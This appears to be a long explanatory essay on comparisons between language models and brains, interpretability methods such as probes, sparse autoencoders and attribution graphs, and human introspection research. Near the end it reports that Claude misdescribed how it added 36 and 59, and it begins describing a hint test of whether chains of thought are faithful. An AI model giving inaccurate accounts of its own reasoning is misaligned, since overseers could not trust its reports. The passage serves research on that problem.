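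Nine patients with electrodes recording their brain activity listened to a podcast without being asked to guess upcoming words. Using the identity of each word, Goldstein and colleagues could predict some of this activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. The most telling cases are the words that GPT-2 guessed wrongly, such as "rainforest" after "our story begins deep in the", where it predicted "ocean". Activity before such words matched the wrong guess, and activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard.

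GPT-2 also gives a word different activations in different contexts, so "shot" differs between a camera, a bar and a basketball game. These activations predicted the brain recordings better than static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stay the same wherever the word appears. When Goldstein and colleagues swapped the activations for two uses of the same word, the predictions became much worse. They concluded that brains and models both predict the next word, measure how unexpected the actual word was and represent words in context, but they did not claim that the internal mechanisms are the same.

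### A model with no words in it

Schrimpf and colleagues chose the test sentences at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used to fit the regression. Recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other for reasons largely unrelated to the text. The regression can therefore score well by learning roughly how active a voxel was during each passage.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model that contains no information about any word. It only gives each passage an arbitrary code and gives neighbouring sentences similar codes. Under the 2021 method of testing, it predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When they tested it on whole passages left out of training, its score fell to zero, because the codes for those passages were arbitrary. GPT2-XL's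 score also fell, but stayed above zero.

Hadidi and colleagues then examined what was left of GPT2-XL's success. They built a rival from simple features, such as the position of a word or sentence in the text and the number of words in each scan. For the passages they added static word vectors. They fitted one regression to the simple features, one to GPT2-XL and one to both, and calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (*R*²(both) − *R*²(simple)) / *R*²(GPT2-XL)

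where *R*² is the share of variance in the left-out recordings that each regression explains. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 10%, the simple features 9% and both together 10.5%. GPT2-XL then adds 1.5 points to the simple features, which is 15% of its own score, so the simple features account for the other 85%.

| Recordings | People | GPT2-XL's score in 2021, relative to the ceiling | Share of GPT2-XL's success that simple features account for |
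| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scans, reading passages | 10 | close to 100% | over 85% |
| Electrodes, reading sentences | 5 | close to 100% | over 80% |
| Scans, listening to stories | 5 | 32% | nearly 100% |

Among models that take context into account, those that predicted words better no longer predicted the brain better. Position and word rate also accounted for more than 98% of the untrained network's success. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, had already explained how a random network can carry such information. Even with random weights, GPT-2's neurons have a positive output on average, so summing their activations over a sentence gives a total that grows with the number of words.

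Some of these simple features may reflect real language processing. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises from word to word as the meaning of the sentence builds up, so a feature that records only a word's position will pick up that rise. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of position from that of meaning in these data. They add that small datasets put large models at a disadvantage.

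### What is left of the match

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the paper by Goldstein and colleagues, reviewed a draft of the re-analysis in *Open reviews* (2025). He called its criticism of the method "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. Most laboratories hold out continuous stretches of text or whole stories for testing. Hadidi and colleagues agree, and found that only one of 28 studies using other recordings had shuffled its data.

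Nastase also pointed out that larger studies still find a link between predicting words and predicting brain activity. In one of them, *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) recorded 102 people reading 400 sentences. In *LITcoder*, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) found that small language models did better than word rate and static word vectors on all three sets of story recordings they tested. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations remain when researchers compress the activations into fewer numbers, so they don't depend on having a huge number of weights to adjust.

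Language models predict brain activity, but their advantage over older methods is smaller than it first seemed. *How well do language models describe the brain?* (Fodor, 2025) re-analysed six fMRI datasets with 74 people and found a modest advantage over static word vectors that varied between datasets. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The match between models and brain activity held in all three languages, but context-dependent activations did not consistently beat static vectors. The match also hardly changed across the model's layers, which counts against the idea that these layers correspond to successive stages in the brain.

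*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports evidence for that idea. In electrode recordings from Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, deeper layers of the model corresponded to later moments in the brain's response to a word. This result and the fMRI result could both be right, because fMRI is too slow to show the order of events within a single word.

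Even a large and reliable match between a language model and brain activity would not show why the match exists. A person and a model that process the same story both have to register its words and its subject, but they could do this by quite different steps. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against inferring that the brain predicts words just because a word-predicting model fits its activity. It is safer to treat a failure to predict brain activity as evidence against a model working as the brain does, since a model that did should be able to predict that activity.

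Another explanation of the match, from Antonello and Huth's *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, is that training on next-word prediction teaches a model many useful things about language, and a brain may have learned the same things for other reasons. In line with this, *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* finds that the words a model relies on to predict the next word are largely different from the words that make it match the brain.

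*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports on models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. These models did worse on tests of grammar and meaning, which the paper presents as evidence that language ability requires a match with the brain. But brain activity during reading carries information about grammar and meaning, so training a model to predict it badly might remove that information directly. The model would then do worse even if its processing had never resembled the brain's.

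### Who did what to whom

Ordinary stories are a poor test of whether a model combines words as people do, because passages with different meanings usually have different words as well. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". James Fodor, the first author, also argued in TNW that neural networks learn differently from brains.

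Thirty people read 108 such sentences in a scanner. For each pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the model's two lists of numbers were. They then correlated the two measures across the 918 pairs that shared many of their words. Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

| Method of representing a sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
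| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of static word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Word vectors grouped by role (who acts, who receives) | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | not tested | 0.838 |

A negative correlation means that the pairs a method rated as more alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers outperformed an average that ignores word order, but did worse than a method designed to track roles. This is evidence that a transformer's summary of a sentence is not organised like the brain's.

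This is weaker evidence about what transformers can work out. GPT-4 agreed with people best of all when asked directly, and the winning method uses GPT-4 to label the roles. All the correlations with brain activity are tiny. Even people's own ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain data, which raises doubts about how much of the meaning these scans capture.

### Language and thought in the brain

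Nancy Kanwisher's confidence that language and thought are separate in the brain owes much to work by Evelina Fedorenko, another MIT neuroscientist, and her colleagues. They locate each person's language network by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads nonsense words. The network lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds strongly to speech and writing but hardly at all to arithmetic. Other frontal and parietal areas become more active as arithmetic problems get harder. The stroke patients who can still reason after losing most of their language have damage to the language network, and some can also work out what other people are thinking.

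Some commentators conclude from this that language models cannot think. They argue that language and thought are different, and that a model trained on language has learned only language.

The brain data don't support that conclusion, because a network can learn more from text than how language works. Text contains sums, proofs, plans and arguments, and a network that can add will more often predict the last line of a worked sum correctly. Reinforcement learning also trains models directly on mathematics and code. Scans of people's brains can't show whether a model has learned to reason. A division between areas of the human brain also doesn't show that other systems need the same division. One computer chip, for example, can run both a word processor and a spreadsheet.

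Fedorenko and several colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that language and thinking are different abilities, so fluent writing is poor evidence of sound reasoning. Early language models, for example, wrote smoothly but failed at simple arithmetic. The stroke patients, however, had learned to reason before they lost their language, so their cases don't rule out that words play a part in learning to think.

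The separation of language from reasoning in the brain creates a bigger problem for people who cite brain scores as evidence that models think like humans. Schrimpf et al. and Hadidi et al. both studied the language network, so a perfect score would show only that a model handles sentences like a part of the brain that seems to do little reasoning. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) goes beyond that network by specialising models in six cognitive domains and comparing each with the matching brain regions. But the people in its recordings were only listening or reading, so it can't compare the steps that models and humans take to solve a problem.

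### What a child hears

Language models learn differently from people, but this is only indirect evidence about how the models think. One person can learn merge sort from a book and another by trial and error, and both may end up following the same steps.

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 100 million by the age of fourteen, though the number varies a great deal between families. James Fodor puts GPT-3's training data at 400 billion words, 4,000 times as many. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model that became Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times what the child hears.

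The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much training text a language model needs. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, including transcripts of speech to children. In some of the tests, the model chooses between two sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". In the first year, the best entry did about as well on grammar as models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants started with easy text to imitate childhood, but this mostly made little difference. The winners improved the design of the network instead.

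These results weaken the claim that a machine needs thousands of times more text than a child to learn grammar. They are also relevant to the old theory that the core of language is innate. According to the review *Brain-AI convergence*, recent computational work shows that some language functions researchers once thought impossible to learn can be learned from experience. But grammar is a small part of what a teenager can do. No BabyLM entry has come close to the general abilities of the largest models, and nobody knows how much text those abilities require.

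A child also has other sources of information. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres, and if each carried one byte a second, they would deliver about 10¹⁴ bytes in the roughly 16,000 hours a child is awake before the age of four. Llama 3.1's training text was about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. However, much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. Evolution has given the brain a head start too, but nobody can say how many words of training text it is equivalent to.

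### Whether brains could use backpropagation

Neuroscientists widely agree, as James Fodor reported, that the brain can't use the textbook version of backpropagation, and a tiny network makes the reason clear. Suppose an input *x* passes through a connection of strength *w*₁ to a middle neuron, and from there through a connection of strength *w*₂ to the output:

output = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*

Suppose an input *x* passes through two connections in a row, with strengths *w*₁ and *w*₂. If the output is too high by an amount *e*, backpropagation lowers *w*₁ in proportion to *e* × *w*₂ × *x*, so the correction to the first connection depends on the strength of the second. A computer can look up *w*₂, but the brain has no known way to send the strength of a later connection back to an earlier one, and most connections in the brain carry signals in only one direction.

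In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced *w*₂ in the correction with a fixed random number. The networks still learned, because their forward connections gradually aligned with the random numbers. For instance, if *w*₂ and its replacement are both positive, the correction has the right sign even though its size is wrong. The method works on small problems but has done much worse on large ones, such as recognising ImageNet photographs.

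Other proposals rely on the brain's many backward connections, which run from later areas to earlier ones. Signals along these connections could nudge earlier neurons towards the activity that would have produced a better result. Each connection could then adjust itself using only the activity at its two ends. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain first settles into the improved activity and only then changes its connections. In their simulations, this worked better than backpropagation when a learner saw few examples or its surroundings kept changing. Experimenters have only begun to test such theories in living brains, so how the brain corrects errors remains unknown.

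## How do researchers trace a network's reasoning, and what have they found?

Some methods of looking inside a language model show only that the network contains a piece of information. Stronger methods show that the network uses it, and the strongest show how several pieces of information form a causal chain.

### Finding information in the activations

A probe is a small program that learns to read one kind of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score:

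score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h*'s are the activations of one layer at one token. Training sets the *w*'s and *b* so that the score is high when the information is present and low when it isn't. To find out whether a model registers the past tense, for example, a researcher would label many sentences as past or not, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. The model itself doesn't change during this training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a long catalogue of what activations contain.

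Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to test whether models choose a rhyme in advance. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and let it write the second, which might end in "night". They used a probe to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. On average the word came eight tokens later. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead does no better than guessing from how common each token is. In the couplets, probes at the line break did much better, and also beat probes at later points in the second line. In Google's Gemma 3 models, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion.

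This may not be planning, because the line break comes right after "fright". Its activations may contain the sound of that word only because attention blends in information from earlier tokens, and the rest of the network may never use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simple counterexample, a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although producing them takes no planning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers because a probe detects something without explaining what that thing does.

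### Testing whether the network uses it

Interventions can show whether a network uses a piece of information. Researchers can set an activation to zero, add something to it (steering), or replace it with the activation the same model had while processing a different text (patching). The Jacobian lens, a method from 2026, also interprets activations by their effect on what a model may output later.

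Ma and Rui patched the activations at the line break. They ran a model on a first line with a different rhyme, saved its activations there, and swapped them in while the model processed the original line. If the model takes its rhyme from the line break, its second line should now rhyme with the substituted first line.

When Ma and Rui swapped the activations at the line break in layer 33 of the largest Gemma 3 model, the rhyme changed in 63% of samples. Swaps there almost never changed the rhyme in Alibaba's Qwen3 32B or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although probes had found the rhyme at the line break in those models too. To change their rhymes, Ma and Rui had to swap the activations at the last word of the first line. All three models write rhyming couplets, but only Gemma uses the rhyme information at the line break to do it.

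They then looked for the parts of Gemma that move the rhyme to the line break. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, each of which computes its own scores and moves its own information. Swapping the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but swapping the outputs of five heads together, in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of first lines.

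This combination of probes and interventions became well known through research on the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still read the contents of each square from its activations. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. When they edited the activations to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

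Chess networks gave similar results. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in the layers of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that another chess network's choice of move depended on activations that represented a good move later in the game.

Like the Othello network, people who follow a game from a list of moves keep track of the board, but these experiments don't show whether the network updates its representation of the board as people do. Chess players and the chess network both look ahead, but players consider possible moves one after another over seconds or minutes, while the network found its move in a single pass through its layers.

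### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The next step is to find out what the activations stand for. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would have one meaning, but a single neuron in a language model may respond to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis, that networks overlap their features, would explain this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do overlap them.

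Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, using only two numbers. The two numbers are a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 that starts at the centre, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The network stores A by moving from the centre to the tip of A's arrow, and stores A and B together by following one arrow and then the other. To read a feature back, it measures how far the point lies in the direction of that feature's arrow and replaces any negative result with zero. In symbols,

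*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the strengths of the features, the columns of *W* are the arrows, and *h* is the stored point. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying by it takes all three readings at once. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is an adjustment, zero in this example.

| Features present at full strength | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C | After cutting negatives to zero |
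| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone. Each arrow points partly away from the others, so the false readings for the other two features are negative and the cut removes them. When A and B are both present, each lowers the other's reading by half. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the network loses all three features.

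Without the cut, each feature in the triangle would produce two false readings of −0.5 when it appeared on its own, so the squared errors for the three features would add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Storing A and B at right angles and ignoring C would give a lower total error of 1. With the cut, the triangle's error on single features is zero.

The triangle also works only if the features are rare. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present half the time, 57% do. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When all the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was present 20% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was present 10% of the time,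 they stored all five, as a pentagon.

A list of thousands of numbers has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular arrows grows exponentially with the length of the list, and such arrows barely interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks. Researchers are still working out the toy model itself, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies when such a network stores all its features and when it leaves some out. Many neuroscientists similarly think that groups of cells represent things together and that each cell takes part in several groups.

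### Splitting activations into features

If a network stores features as overlapping arrows, researchers need to find the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from recorded activations:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*

Here *x* is the list of activations and *z* is a much longer list of features. The second line tries to rebuild the activations from the features, and *x̂* is the result. Training sets *E*, *D*, *c* and *d*, and each column of *D* is one feature's arrow. The training makes this loss as small as possible:

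loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Because its three arrows cancel, the feature strengths (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) rebuild the same point, so the error term is the same for both. The penalty is lower for the first, whose strengths add up to 1 instead of 7. Training also has to limit the length of the arrows. Otherwise, tiny feature strengths and long arrows could rebuild the same points with almost no penalty.

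*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that this is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on in the 1990s to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Sparse autoencoders therefore draw on a theory of the brain, but this is no evidence that language models work like brains, because researchers add the sparsity penalty when they train the autoencoder, after the language model has finished training.

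Anthropic's 2023 summary *Towards monosemanticity* describes how researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models in public use. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more probable. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but its effect at an unnaturally high strength is weak evidence of what it does at its usual strength. Researchers also disagree about how well features match the units that networks actually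 use.

A long conversation can activate millions of features, many of which concern only syntax or particular tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to average the activations over a whole message before splitting them into features. In one test, a small Qwen model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 (the correct answer is 88). An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

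### Linking features into a chain

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't show how the features at one layer produce those at the next. Researchers use transcoders for that. These have almost the same equations as sparse autoencoders, but they predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so their features can stand in for the neurons.

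Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Their loss adds up the errors over all the layers, and its penalty for each feature is

*λ* tanh(*c* × length of the feature's arrows × *z*)

The constant *c* sets how quickly the penalty rises. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active at each token.

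For a given prompt, researchers use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features caused which others and how strongly. They construct it as follows:

1. Replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features, and add a correction wherever the features don't reproduce the original output.
2. Fix the attention scores at the values they had for this prompt. A feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections.
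3. Calculate each contribution as the activation of the earlier feature times the weight of its connection to the later one. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. Delete the parts that have little effect on the answer. This typically removes nine in ten of the features and corrections, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.
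5. Label the remaining features, put similar ones into groups and look for the main paths from the prompt to the answer.

The graph shows which information moved from one word to another, but it doesn't show why the attention heads moved it, because researchers hold the attention scores fixed.

The graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues disabled features one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence their graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted the effects well but imperfectly.

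### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method worked satisfactorily on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

In one example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have learned from its training text that Dallas and Austin often appear together, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph of the model's computation contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that prepare the model to name a capital, and these combined to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

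Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features. Without the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Without the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done that.

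Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, found the same route in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons, so it isn't an artefact of transcoders. They also automated the labelling of neuron groups, which people had done by hand. To score a label, they had a language model use it to predict how the group would behave. The automatic labels were about as good as human ones at predicting which words activate a group (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and better at predicting its effect on the answer (0.81 against 0.65).

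People seem to make similar links. They read "stripes" aloud slightly faster after reading "lion", apparently because "lion" brings "tiger" to mind. Nobody has shown that people answer the Dallas question by combining a two-step route with a shortcut, as the model does, but human memory can use either.

Another example from Lindsey and colleagues looks more like reasoning. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and had Claude name one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these features made the model more likely to name other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of trouble with the gallbladder or bile ducts.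 *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this example to argue that Claude took a route that resembles understanding. The route also resembles that of doctors, who, in studies where they thought aloud, formed a few possible diagnoses early and then chose questions to test them.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The circuits were largely the same in all three, with separate features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. Bilingual people also seem to share concepts between their languages, since a word in one speeds up their recognition of a related word in the other.

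### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude can represent possible rhymes before it starts writing a line. They had expected a model that writes one token at a time to write most of the line first and then find a last word that fits. They gave Claude a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable earlier in the line.

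When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. With "green" inserted after a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

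The evidence from other models is mixed, partly because researchers use "planning" to mean two things. In forward planning, something inside the model causes a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, it also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for both kinds of planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme correctly. A Gemma model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" now wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the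 first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the middle of the line already favoured that rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion weights.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. In their circuits, the model does little planning when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features for the end of a line of poetry become active and cause attention to copy the rhyme from the end of the first line. When the researchers swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the earlier words in the second line made that rhyme no easier to reach. Maar and colleagues may have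 got a different result because they removed the first line, so even a slight lean towards a rhyme could show up.

The Qwen models do plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job. In the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen traced, features for "accountant" became active first and helped produce "an". Disabling them made "an" less probable. In smaller models that wrongly chose "a", making these features five times as active often corrected the mistake.

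People also plan their words ahead. English speakers choose "an" before they say "accountant", so they must already have the next word's sound in mind. In a well-known slip of the tongue, someone who meant to say "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument", changing the article to suit the mistaken word. Experiments have also found that people plan a little way ahead, though they studied ordinary speech and not how poets find rhymes. Claude's couplet is like that of a poet who picks the rhyme first and writes towards it, while Qwen's is more like that of someone who remembers near the end of the line that it has to rhyme.

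### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does it differently. Its features form two main paths that run side by side:

- An approximate path combines features for "about 36" and "about 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- A last-digit path uses features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

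The estimate of 92 and the last digit of 5 together give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The method doesn't need a carry, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one.

The researchers then interfered with each path. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the approximate path hardly changed, and the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the ones place. They warn against reading too much into this, because suppressing the features for 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. When they suppressed the approximate features, the last-digit path did not change.

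The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of references, for example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is dated 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model seems to have learned a general way to add these digits, not just the answers to written sums.

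People do some of this too. They memorise the sums of single digits, and they reject 36 + 59 = 195 faster than 36 + 59 = 96, which suggests that they estimate the size of a sum as well as calculating it. But an adult who adds on paper works through the columns in order, and people are slower when a sum needs a carry. The model answers in one pass through the same layers whether or not there is a carry, so by Pylyshyn's test it is not strongly equivalent to someone using the school method.

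Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do them.

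## Can a model tell us how it reached an answer?

Claude said it had added numbers using the method taught in school, but its circuits had used a different one. People also misreport how they think, and psychologists measured this decades before anyone could ask a language model the same question.

### How people explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The preference for the right may not be general, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments in which people favoured the middle of a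 row. Even so, the stockings were identical, so a difference in quality can't have been the reason for the choices.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions, such as one asking them to name a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%, so about half of those who gave it would have said something else without the pair. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some of the expected answers no student reported an influence, and for others the number who did was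 more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment from 1931 by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone in this group said that the twirling weight had helped and that the moving cord had played no part.

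Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. They report that people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, including the wrong ones. On this account, people's explanations are right when the real cause is also the obvious one, so a driver who says "I stopped because the light changed" is probably correct.

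Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their experiments have limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and the questions came seconds or minutes after the event. People questioned in the middle of a task might answer more accurately.

A later experiment could catch individual false explanations. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in 13% of the 354 such trials, and in at most 26% when later reports were included. They noticed it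 no more often when the two faces looked less alike.

Independent raters found the explanations for switched photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations for real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so it can't have been their reason for picking her. Others praised a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so they must have been remembering the original. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches.

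This shows that we can't tell whether a reason is true from how confident or detailed it is, though it doesn't show that the reasons people gave for their real choices were false.

### Slipping a hint into the question

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it isn't an explanation made up afterwards, but it could still leave out something that affected the answer. To find out, researchers use a test that resembles Maier's:

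1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the researchers count the hint as the cause.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

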